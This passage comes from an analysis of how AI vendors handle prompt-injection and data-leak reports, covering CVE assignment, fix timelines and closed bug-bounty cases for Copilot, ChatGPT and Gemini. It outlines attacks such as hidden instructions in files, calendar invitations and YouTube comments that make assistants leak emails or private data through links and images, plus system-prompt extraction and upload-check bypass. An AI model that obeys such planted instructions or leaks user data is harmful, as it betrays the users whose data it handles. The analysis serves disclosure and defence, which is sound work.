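This is hard to reconcile with the rule against deciding solely by type of technology. OpenAI could reply that its word "generally" leaves room for exceptions, and that the CVE Program only recommends CVEs for harmful flaws. The reply would be more convincing if there were a known exception.

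It is also unclear whether OpenAI's policy counts as announcing in advance that it won't assign a CVE. If it does, a Root would have to rule on any ChatGPT flaw once the flaw was public and someone had asked for a CVE. Otherwise, the researcher must first ask OpenAI and wait up to 72 hours.

Another change in version 4.2.0 may affect OpenAI. Every CNA must now offer a way to request a CVE without terms that restrict assigning or publishing it, or lose its right to decide first. OpenAI asks people who report flaws to keep the details confidential while it works on a fix, but it also gives an email address for questions about its CVE process, which may satisfy the rule.

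### Counting the CVEs

The CVEs below are the known ones for prompt injection or data theft in Copilot, those that trackers list for OpenAI, and one for Gemini Enterprise. There may be others.

| CVE | Product | Flaw | Prompt injection? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-32711 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | EchoLeak | Yes |
| CVE-2026-24299 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Copirate 365 | Yes |
| CVE-2026-42824 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | SearchLeak | Yes |
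| CVE-2026-24301 | Consumer Copilot | CoSnitch | Yes |
| CVE-2026-26164 | Microsoft 365 Copilot | Data theft with no action by the victim | Unclear |
| CVE-2026-1727 | Gemini Enterprise | Information disclosure | Unclear |
| CVE-2025-43714 | ChatGPT | Displayed a type of picture file in a way that could run an attacker's web code | No |
| CVE-2025-7021 | OpenAI Operator | A website could imitate browser controls | No |
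| CVE-2025-54558 | OpenAI Codex | Use of functions from an untrusted source | No |
| CVE-2025-59532 | OpenAI Codex | Escape from the isolated environment | No |

Microsoft has at least four CVEs for prompt injection in its assistants, while no one has clearly identified any for Google or OpenAI. These CVEs are hard to count exactly because the CVE list has no consistent label for such attacks. Microsoft files EchoLeak and CoSnitch under different categories and titles both "Information Disclosure Vulnerability", so a search for "prompt injection" could miss them.

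VulDB's *Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise up to 11/11 Agentspace Service information disclosure* attributes the Gemini Enterprise flaw to an "unknown function" of one of the product's services. The product and type of harm match GeminiJack, but they would match many other flaws equally well. RadicalNotion.AI's *What is the GoogleCloud CNA?* counted 21 CVEs that Google Cloud had published since 2025, and Gemini was not among the five products it listed as most frequent.

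OpenAI's CVE count varies by tracker. cvelogic's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & CVE List* listed two in mid-2026, the ChatGPT and Operator flaws. AKAOMA's *openai CVE Vulnerabilities & Metrics* listed one in March 2026, apparently the Operator flaw, based on its date. Other trackers include flaws in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Trackers sort entries by the vendor and product names in each record, and different CNAs can write those names differently.

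Neither of the two flaws on cvelogic's list involves a hijacked model. CVE-2025-7021 affected Operator, an agent that used a web browser for the user. It let a hostile site trick the user by filling the screen with a fake browser and capturing what they typed. CVE-2025-43714 is closer to the picture leak because the fault lay in how ChatGPT displayed an answer, but it allowed code to run in the user's browser.

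It is unclear who assigned these two CVEs, because cvelogic hides the assigners' email addresses. They predate OpenAI's policy by four and six months, and they concern products that run on OpenAI's servers, which OpenAI now generally excludes, so they may well have come from another CNA. If so, outsiders can get ChatGPT flaws onto the CVE list, and a count of CVEs is a poor measure of a vendor's openness.

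### How long the fixes took

The table leaves out reports that the vendor closed without making a known change. "None known" means that neither the researcher nor the vendor is known to have mentioned a CVE.

| Case | Reported | Fixed | Time | CVE | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat picture leak | 8 April 2023 | 15 June 2023 | 68 days | None known | Unknown |
| ChatGPT picture leak | 9 April 2023 | Partly, in late December 2023 | Over 8 months | None known | Unknown |
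| Bard picture leak | 19 September 2023 | 19 October 2023 | 30 days | None known | Unknown |
| NotebookLM picture leak | 4 December 2023 | By 19 April 2024 | Up to 137 days | None known | Unknown |
| SpAIware (ChatGPT) | June 2024 | September 2024 | About 3 months | None known | Unknown |
| Rehberger's url_safe evasions | October 2024 | Around August 2025 | About 10 months | None known | Unknown |
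| EchoLeak | January 2025 | May or June 2025 | 4 to 5 months | CVE-2025-32711 | Unknown |
| ShadowLeak (ChatGPT) | 18 June 2025 | Early August 2025 | About 7 weeks | None known | Unknown |
| Reprompt | 31 August 2025 | 13 January 2026 | 135 days | None known | Unknown |
| ZombieAgent (ChatGPT) | 26 September 2025 | 16 December 2025 | 81 days | None known | Unknown |
| Copirate 365, leak through web pages | 16 October 2025 | 5 March 2026 | 140 days | CVE-2026-24299 | Bounty, amount unknown |
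| Copirate 365, stored instruction | 19 November 2025 | 6 December 2025 | 17 days | None known | Unknown |
| CoSnitch | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | About 8 months | CVE-2026-24301 | Unknown |
| SearchLeak | Unknown | By 4 June 2026 | Unknown | CVE-2026-42824 | Unknown |
| GeminiJack | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Unknown |
| Miggo's calendar attack (Gemini) | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Unknown |

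Most of these dates come from the researchers. The CVE Program does not require entries to include the date of the report or the fix. Microsoft reserved EchoLeak's CVE on 9 April 2025, so it had presumably acknowledged the flaw by then, but the entry does not show when Aim reported it or when Microsoft fixed it. The CoSnitch notice says only that Microsoft had dealt with the flaw by the day of publication.

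Reports can also date a fix differently. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak about seven weeks after the report but didn't confirm this to Radware until day 77. Microsoft was sending its fix for the Copirate leak to users after 132 days and closed the case eight days later. A difference of a week or two between vendors may only reflect which date the researcher recorded.

The intervals are more reliable as evidence that users stayed exposed for a long time. All but two of the leaks with known dates took more than six weeks to fix. Some intervals understate the exposure because a narrow fix still allowed a similar attack. OpenAI fixed ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent separately, and 181 days passed between the first report and the second fix. The intervals also exclude the time each flaw existed before a researcher reported it.

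These fix times are weak evidence about which vendor is fastest, since the fixes differed in size and the published cases are not a representative sample. The flaws with CVEs seem to have taken longer to fix than most of the others, but all of those CVEs are Microsoft's, and Microsoft promises CVEs only for its most serious cloud flaws, which may be harder to fix.

### What outsiders can verify

Researchers can keep an old version of installed software and compare it with the new one to see what the vendor changed. But nobody outside Microsoft can run Copilot as it was before the EchoLeak fix. Reddy and Gujral studied the attack after the fix, so they had no vulnerable copy to test.

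Outsiders can still test a fix that enforces a set rule. A researcher can read a website's Content Security Policy, or ask ChatGPT to load an address that should fail and check whether a request reaches the server. If the fix is for a link that submits its own prompt, they can open the link and see whether the website waits for the user before submitting it. The results of these tests don't depend on how the model words its reply.

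Researchers can also use a testable fix to work out where to look next. OpenAI's rule after ShadowLeak was clear enough for Radware to find a way around it, which became ZombieAgent. An attacker could have done the same, but OpenAI learned of the gap sooner because Radware could work out what had changed.

A retrained model or a new filter is much harder to check. An attack may fail because the vendor has fixed the flaw, because the model happened to respond differently that time, or because the filter recognises that particular text. Repeating the attack helps only a little. If it works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. An attack that still works 14% of the time would fail 20 times running in about 5% of tests, so 20 straight failures rule out only success rates above about 14%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1%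 takes about 300 failures.

As with one-click links, a 1% success rate may be enough for an attacker who can target many employees. Even 300 failures would test only one wording, and the attacker can try others.

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty can make this harder to notice, because it accepts a third-party injection only if it works at least half the time. If a new filter cut an attack's success rate from 100% to 40%, the attack would still be dangerous, but a new report of it would not qualify.

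Microsoft's finding that it could no longer reproduce Rehberger's memory leak from consumer Copilot has the same weakness. The description may be honest, but users can't tell from it whether they are safe from a slightly different file.

A CVE does not establish that a fix works, because the CVE Program does not test fixes. For CoSnitch, Microsoft's own Security Response Center recorded that it had confirmed the flaw and that an official fix exists. To judge a fix, a reader needs to know whether the vendor changed a rule or only made the attack less likely. None of the Copilot entries or notices explains this.

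### Whether customers need a CVE when they need do nothing

The objections to assigning CVEs for server-side fixes are mostly practical. Companies use CVEs to decide what to update, and an entry that requires no update takes up time without making anyone safer. Security teams already have more entries than they can handle. Many also use programs that match the list against their software's version numbers, which can't work for a service without version numbers. Microsoft's column and the hosted-service tag address most of these objections because administrators can use them to filter out these entries.

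Publishing CVEs can also make a careful vendor look worse than a secretive one. Microsoft's assistants have at least four CVEs for prompt injection and ChatGPT has none, but the cases in the table don't suggest that ChatGPT was safer. OpenAI's policy on server-side flaws would give it an advantage with buyers who compare the totals.

A stronger objection, specific to prompt injection, is that if the vendor's fix is only a filter, a detailed public description may help attackers find a wording that gets through or try the idea on another company's assistant. But the Copilot entries contain almost no technical detail. EchoLeak's description is a single sentence, and the researchers' own articles reveal far more.

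The best argument for assigning a CVE to a flaw fixed on the server is that customers may still have something to do, even with nothing to install. A company that learns its Copilot could have leaked email for five months can search its logs, decide whether to change passwords that employees emailed, and reconsider which files the assistant may read. The CVE Program's clause on risk assessment by other parties seems to describe this situation. Microsoft's "no customer action" means only that customers need not do anything to fix the flaw.

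A CVE also gives outsiders a place to dispute a vendor's severity score. Microsoft scored EchoLeak at 9.3, but analysts at the National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 because they recorded no loss of integrity and an unchanged scope. Microsoft chose those same settings for SearchLeak a year later. No outside body has published a comparable assessment of ShadowLeak or ZombieAgent, and without a CVE there is no obvious place to publish one.

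These benefits are greater for companies than for individuals. Few people who use ChatGPT or Gemini at home will read a CVE entry, and a message in the app would serve them better. But ChatGPT can also connect to work Gmail accounts, and Gemini can access work calendars. The companies that own those accounts can't assess a leak that only the vendor and one researcher know about.

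## Reports closed as intended behaviour, not applicable or out of scope

Between 2024 and 2026, several researchers wrote about reported problems that a vendor had declined to fix or pay for. In most cases, only the researchers have published the vendor's reply.

### Four reasons to close a report

Vendors word their refusals in many ways, but most come down to four reasons:

- The product works as designed.
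- The attack crosses no security boundary, a limit the vendor undertakes to enforce, such as one user's data being closed to another.
- The vendor already knows about the problem.
- The product or the type of flaw is outside the bounty.

When a vendor closes a report because the behaviour is intended or crosses no security boundary, it is judging the flaw itself. It can also close a report because someone had already reported the flaw or because the flaw doesn't qualify for a bounty. In those cases it may agree with everything the researcher wrote, and may still fix the flaw.

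"Works as designed" and "no boundary crossed" often apply together. If a user asks ChatGPT to run a program in the isolated environment that OpenAI provides for that purpose, the feature has worked as designed and the user has reached nobody else's data. But a feature can work as designed and still give one person's data to another. In 2023 OpenAI reportedly considered ChatGPT's display of external images a feature, which was true but left open whether it also exposed users' conversations.

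The label on a closed report rarely shows which of the four reasons applied. Google's "Won't fix" covers several of them, and "Not applicable" from OpenAI's programme could mean almost any of them.

### Four findings that stayed inside Copilot

In January 2026, a dispute between Microsoft and the security engineer John Russell over four findings about Copilot became public. BleepingComputer covered it on 6 January, and Mynavi News' *AIの脆弱性とは何か、Microsoftとセキュリティ研究者の間で論争に* (2026) summarises that article in Japanese. TecnetOne's *Copilot and prompt injection* says that Russell used direct and indirect prompt injection to expose Copilot's system prompt. According to HackingPassion, he also got a forbidden type of file past Copilot's upload check and ran commands in its sandbox, the isolated environment where it executes code. He probably reached four findings by counting direct and indirect injection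 separately.

Microsoft said the reports were out of scope under its published criteria. According to Mynavi News, the company gave three examples of why a report might be out of scope: the attack crosses no security boundary, affects only the researcher's own environment, or reveals only low-privilege information. Microsoft didn't say which reasons applied to which findings, but this is fairly easy to guess.

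The system prompt is presumably the low-privilege information. Microsoft's bug bar already states that extracting it is not a vulnerability, so Russell had little reason to expect a different answer. The indirect version of the attack changes little, because if a stranger's document makes Copilot show the user its system prompt, the stranger gains nothing. Commands run in the sandbox affect only the user's own temporary environment unless they escape it. The accounts of Russell's finding don't describe him leaving the sandbox or reaching another customer's data.

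The upload check is harder to judge because Microsoft built a control that failed. Mynavi News reports that another researcher agreed with Russell that this was a vulnerability. Others saw only poor input validation and thought it wrong to press Microsoft over individual instances. Whether it is a vulnerability depends on why Microsoft restricts uploads. Bypassing the check weakens a security boundary if some file types could harm Microsoft's service or its other customers, but only wastes an upload if Copilot simply can't read them. Microsoft is not known to have explained its reason.

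A weak upload check also has little to do with the model, so the AI bug bar may be the wrong standard for rating it. Microsoft said in *Exciting updates to the Copilot AI bounty program* (2025) that it would also rate reports on consumer Copilot by an older bug bar for online services. If Russell tested the consumer version, his upload finding could in principle have earned a rating under the older bar, even though it had no value as an AI flaw.

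Russell tried the same methods on Anthropic's assistant Claude, which refused them all, according to HackingPassion. This suggests that Microsoft could make Copilot more resistant, but it doesn't show that Copilot's behaviour harmed anyone. A model's refusals also aren't guaranteed, and different wording might get past them.

Microsoft had already awarded a bounty for another prompt injection report on Copilot, a data leak that Rehberger describes on Embrace The Red, and it later gave that leak a CVE. Both men got Copilot to do things its makers did not intend, but Rehberger could show a private email arriving on his server. According to Mynavi News' summary, BleepingComputer concluded that researchers see a vulnerability wherever there is a risk, while Microsoft requires a clear breach of a boundary. Microsoft's definition is narrow, but researchers can use it to predict how most reports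 will end.

### A leak that Microsoft fixed but did not pay for

Adam Logue's *Microsoft 365 Copilot arbitrary data exfiltration via Mermaid diagrams* describes a leak outside Microsoft's bounty, which the company accepted as a vulnerability and fixed without paying him. Mermaid is a notation for describing diagrams in text, and Copilot turned that text into pictures with working links. Hidden instructions in an Excel file made Copilot collect the user's recent emails and draw a diagram with a fake login button. The button's link contained the emails, so clicking it sent them to the attacker.

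According to Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability*, Logue reported the full attack on 15 August 2025, after talking to Microsoft Security Response Center staff at the DEF CON conference. Microsoft had trouble reproducing it at first, and he sent video evidence. The company confirmed the flaw on 8 September and had fixed it by 26 September, removing interactive links from Copilot's diagrams.

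Microsoft took 42 days to fix the flaw, less than it took for any other Copilot leak with known dates except Rehberger's stored instruction. Logue's case is therefore no evidence that engineers neglect flaws that earn no bounty. But one quick fix can't establish a rule, and removing links from diagrams was probably a smaller job than closing EchoLeak.

Logue received no award because Microsoft's bounty covered consumer Copilot and he had attacked the business version. Microsoft's rules for the consumer programme apply to products researchers test with a personal account. The gap was odd because the business version can reach much more data. Under the rules Microsoft later wrote for work and school accounts, a report like Logue's could have earned an award.

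### The log viewer that OpenAI's triagers closed

PromptArmor, an AI security company, reported an image-based data leak to OpenAI on 17 November 2025. The leak was in the web page where developers read the logs of apps they have built on OpenAI's models.

PromptArmor built a mock app of the kind that banks use to check a customer's identity. The app gave the model the customer's private details together with text from the web, and a stranger had planted instructions in that text. The attack then went as follows:

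1. The model wrote the address of a picture on the attacker's server and added the customer's data to the end.
2. The app's own safeguard, a second model that checks answers, blocked the answer and flagged it for review.
3. A developer opened the log to see what had gone wrong.
4. OpenAI's log viewer displayed the picture, and the developer's browser sent the customer's data to the attacker.

The app's safeguard worked and flagged the answer, which gave the developer a reason to open the log. PromptArmor says apps with other protections were also exposed, including those that remove pictures from every answer, because the log keeps the original answer. A user who got an oddly empty reply might mark it as bad, which could also lead a developer to open the log. PromptArmor found the same insecure display in several of OpenAI's preview pages for people building agents and chat apps.

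Bugcrowd's staff assess reports before OpenAI sees them. PromptArmor gave them step-by-step instructions on 20 November and answered questions on 24, 25 and 26 November. On 4 December they closed the report as not applicable. PromptArmor then published the attack, and says OpenAI learned of the report only after that. OpenAI confirmed the flaw and reopened the case on 22 January 2026, saying that a fix was under way. Neither OpenAI nor PromptArmor is known to have announced that the fix is finished.

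None of the four reasons for closing a report fits this one well. Customer data reached an outside server, which is the kind of "directly verifiable security impact" OpenAI asks for in its rules. OpenAI had been checking picture addresses in ChatGPT's web app for almost two years, so it plainly did not regard such leaks as intended. The log viewer lacked this check, as the ChatGPT iPhone app had in December 2023. A triager who knew that history would probably have recognised the flaw.

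PromptArmor's explanation is that prompt injection reports are hard to fit into the existing categories. But Bugcrowd had handled a harder one, ZombieAgent, two months earlier, reproducing it and forwarding it to OpenAI within five days. The log viewer report may have confused Bugcrowd's staff because the victim was not the person using the assistant. The customer supplied the data, the developer opened the page, and the attacker had no account with either the app or OpenAI.

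By OpenAI's explanation, the company did not misjudge the report itself, but it chose to let a contractor close reports that its own engineers had never read.

### "Already known" and hard to check

*When your AI Assistant has an evil twin*, by the security company WithSecure, describes an attack in which hostile text turns Gemini against its user. WithSecure says it reported the attack to Google on 19 May 2024 and that Google acknowledged it as an abuse risk on 30 May. The next day, Google said its internal team already knew about the issue and would not fix it for the moment.

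Google replied that it already knew about the flaw and that it would not fix it. If a vendor already knows about a flaw and is about to fix it, a second report adds nothing and there is little reason to pay for it. Google's choice to leave the flaw alone was a separate decision about how much risk to accept. WithSecure was fairly sympathetic to that decision. Google's protections had stopped WithSecure's attempts to make Gemini leak data through pictures and links. The remaining attack relied on deceiving the user, and WithSecure agreed that such attacks are difficult to prevent.

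Researchers generally have to trust a vendor's claim that it already knew about a flaw, since the vendor doesn't have to show them the earlier report. But a duplicate report is a reason to fix the flaw sooner, because if two people have found it independently, an attacker probably could too. Roman Samoilenko and Johann Rehberger both found the ChatGPT picture leak in 2023, months before OpenAI acted on it.

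A closed report can also go out of date. WithSecure could not get Gemini to write a link with private data in its address, but Checkmarx did in October 2025. Either Google's protection had weakened or Checkmarx had found a form of link that WithSecure did not try. Google closed Checkmarx's report too, this time saying a fix was infeasible.

### When a vendor calls the attack social engineering

Google closed two reports about its assistants, saying they involved social engineering, which means deceiving a person to get past a security measure.

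The first report came from Viktor Markopoulos, a researcher at the security company FireTail, on 18 September 2025. Some text characters are invisible on a screen, but a language model can still read them. *ASCII Smuggling in Google Gemini*, his page on the attack under the name vict0ni, describes a calendar invitation that looks like an ordinary meeting but contains hidden text. Gemini also reads this text when it tells the user about the event, so it may give false details.

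Google took no action on a reported attack on Gemini. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* quotes the company as saying that the attack "can only result in social engineering". Google also thought that acting on the report would do little for users. TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue* interprets the reply as leaving responsibility with the user.

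Google did not claim that a fix was impossible, and such a claim would have been hard to defend. Cyber Security News' *ASCII Smuggling Attack Gemini* reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude appeared to remove the invisible characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek passed them on to the model. Ordinary software can remove the characters, so Google would not need a better model to fix the problem.

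Google's doubt about the benefit is better founded. Removing the characters closes only one of many hiding places, and an attacker can move to another. In an attack that Bruce Schneier discusses in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, the researcher Michael Bargury hid instructions to ChatGPT in a document by using tiny white type. FireTail's *Peek a boo emoji smuggling and modern LLMs* (2026) describes text hidden inside an emoji, which a model obeyed once the attacker had also explained how to read it. But the hiding places that are easiest to use are also the easiest to close, and three of Google's competitors seem to have thought this one worth closing.

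Making users responsible for text they can't see is also unfair. Advice about suspicious invitations assumes that they look suspicious, but a user who checked both the calendar entry and Gemini's summary would still see only a meeting.

The other report concerned Ask Studio, an assistant that summarises viewers' comments for YouTube creators. *Leaking YouTube Creators Private Videos* (javoriuski, 2026) describes how a comment could contain instructions to the assistant. At first the comment only made Ask Studio begin its summary with what looked like an official notice from YouTube. Google replied that this was not a security bug, that it "required social engineering" and that the company would not track it.

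javoriuski then changed the comment so that the notice included a link, with the title of one of the creator's private videos in its address. A creator who clicked the link sent the title to the researcher's server. Private titles can reveal unannounced projects or personal matters. Google's answer, by his account, was that this was still not a bug. He published his post in May 2026.

His main objection is that nobody has to persuade the creator to trust a stranger. The creator presses a question that YouTube suggests, and YouTube's own assistant answers it. The creator might never see the hostile comment, because YouTube sends no new notification when someone edits a comment that was harmless at first.

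The objection is right about how the deception works, but it doesn't make the first report a security flaw under any vendor's published rules. A false notice is a distorted summary, which Google leaves to user feedback and Microsoft treats as a content issue. The leak of the title is different, because the attacker gets data that YouTube had promised to keep private. A creator who clicks a link marked as coming from YouTube has not agreed to send anyone a title. Microsoft's bug bar would probably rate the same attack Important, because it steals another user's data with a click. Google may have thought a title too minor or the click too unlikely, but javoriuski's post records no such reason.

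Logue's attack on Copilot is the closest comparison to javoriuski's report. In both cases, an assistant read a stranger's text and displayed a link containing the user's private data, which the user had to click. Microsoft removed the links. Google closed javoriuski's report, as it had closed a similar one from Checkmarx about Gemini seven months earlier. Logue's link carried whole emails, which partly explains the difference. Still, Google appears to treat the user's click as a reason not to count the leak, whereas Microsoft lowers the severity but fixes the flaw.

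### How often reports lead to a change

Refusals like these look less unusual given Google's figures for the first year of its AI rewards, which ended in late 2024. If one in six of 140 reports led to a change, about 117 did not.

That rate was similar to the one for Google's wider reward programme, and it would probably have been lower if Google's staff had been unusually dismissive of AI reports. The comparison is not conclusive, because the reports may have differed in quality, but it suggests that refusing most submissions is normal for any kind of bug.

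The figure doesn't show how many refusals were mistakes. Many of the 117 reports may have concerned jailbreaks, which researchers kept sending although Google excluded them. Others may have described real problems that were too small to matter. If Google wrongly closed one in twenty of the 117 (an invented rate), it would have made about six bad decisions in a year, enough for a steady supply of angry blog posts even though 95% of the closures were correct.

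A vendor can also reject a true report because it can't reproduce the attack. Google says even a clear video is sometimes not enough, because its staff can't tell whether they are doing something wrong, the report is mistaken, or the behaviour occurs only once in a hundred attempts.

If an attack works once in a hundred independent attempts, a triager who tries it ten times has just under a 10% chance of seeing it work (1 − 0.99¹⁰). They would need 69 attempts for an even chance. Few triagers will have time for that, so some reports are probably closed because the attack rarely works, not because the researcher described it incorrectly. Logue's report got through triage because he and Microsoft kept exchanging evidence.

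The figures are also two years old and predate Google's separate AI programme, so the share of reports that lead to a change may have risen or fallen since.

### The case for closing reports

Vendors have to close most reports because they receive so many, and AI reports take longer to test than most. Time that engineers spend on harmless oddities leaves them less for vulnerabilities like EchoLeak. That justifies firm rules and quick refusals of reports that clearly break them, such as Russell's system prompt report. It is a weak reason for closing the log viewer report, since triagers had already spent more than two weeks on it and asked several rounds of questions.

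Vendors also argue that prompt injection has no complete cure, which leaves them building what SoylentNews' *SearchLeak exploit shows why the industry's approach to LLM security fails* calls "complicated and ad hoc guardrails" around the model. If every successful injection counted as a vulnerability, the list would never end. Google makes a related point about jailbreaks, saying that any given model may have infinitely many. It adds that its rule of paying only the first reporter requires it to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same bug, which is difficult.

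That argument doesn't apply to leaks that ordinary software can stop. OpenAI could fix its log viewer, and Google its handling of links in Ask Studio, without improving any model.

The vendors' remaining argument is that a product isn't at fault for what its user approves, which is the reasoning behind GitHub's rule on accepted code changes. That is reasonable only if users can see what they are approving. A creator who clicks "verify" under a YouTube notice has had no real chance to read the address, and a Gemini user can't approve invisible text.

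### The case against

Researchers reply that vendors rate flaws one at a time while attackers combine them. Microsoft rated SearchLeak, which combined three parts, Critical. If someone had reported the parts separately, Microsoft might have had grounds to close each one. Submitting prompts from links was a convenience feature, the list of approved sites should have blocked the image that loaded too early, and Bing's image service was working as intended.

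Rehberger recalls on Embrace The Red that he made the same argument in advance when he reported the picture leak in Google Colab. Google fixed the flaw without paying him, which seems fair because it was not yet dangerous.

Almost any odd behaviour might combine with something else to enable an attack, so a vendor can't rate Russell's system prompt by every future attack it might assist. Varonis found the opening for CoSnitch by asking Copilot how its own links worked, so what an assistant reveals about itself can help an attacker. But Microsoft fixed that flaw by changing the link, and stopping Copilot from revealing how the link worked would only have made the flaw harder to find. A more workable test is whether the part an attack still needs already exists in the product or is on its way. The Colab leak passed that test, because the notebook assistant couldn't yet read the notebook and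 was obviously unfinished. Nobody has publicly described a similar missing part for Russell's findings.

Researchers also complain that triagers close reports too quickly, but the dates only partly support this. OpenAI closed Rehberger's report about a fraudulent GPT in two days, and Google closed Checkmarx's in four. WithSecure waited twelve days for an answer and PromptArmor seventeen. A quick answer is useful when it's right, and the wrong answer PromptArmor received came after questions and several replies. PromptArmor needed a second opinion from someone who worked on the product.

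### Reports that OpenAI closed and later acted on

One way to test the arguments on both sides is to look at reports that a vendor first closed and later acted on, at least in part. OpenAI has three known such cases.

| Report | First answer | What came next | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture leak in ChatGPT, April 2023 | "Won't fix" | A second report, which OpenAI also closed, and a public demonstration | Partial check on pictures in December 2023 |
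| False memories in ChatGPT, May 2024 | "Model Safety Issue" | A second report, which showed messages leaving the app | Fix for the leak in September 2024; false memories remained possible |
| Pictures in the log viewer, November 2025 | "Not applicable" | Publication by PromptArmor | Case reopened in January 2026, with a fix under way |

In the two cases where OpenAI is known to have finished a change, it changed how its software handles images and did not fix the injection itself. The lack of a cure for prompt injection was therefore no reason to refuse those reports or the one about the log viewer. The volume of reports may explain why the log viewer case, which an outside contractor handled, was closed, but it does not explain OpenAI's own 2023 reply, which it sent before it had a bounty programme.

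The memory case supports the researchers' argument about combinations most directly, since OpenAI acted only after Rehberger combined the weakness with a leak. It also supports the vendor a little, because OpenAI's fix was for the leak, which was not in the first report. The reports on the picture leak and the log viewer needed no such escalation, since both already described users' data going to a stranger.

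In every case, OpenAI acted only after the researcher built a stronger attack or published. Publishing can put users at risk, as when PromptArmor described a flaw that still worked. A vendor that closes a report loses much of its influence over when the researcher publishes. Google asks researchers for reasonable notice before they publish and requires it for a reward, but it also says "we buy bugs, not silence", and a researcher whose report earned nothing has no reward to lose.

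No comparable reversals by Google or Microsoft are known. Their first decisions may have been better, or they may have changed products later without telling the researcher, as OpenAI did with ShadowLeak. Google told WithSecure only that it would not fix the problem "for the moment", and Microsoft told Checkmarx that its engineers would look at making Copilot's behaviour clearer. Neither company has said publicly what happened next.
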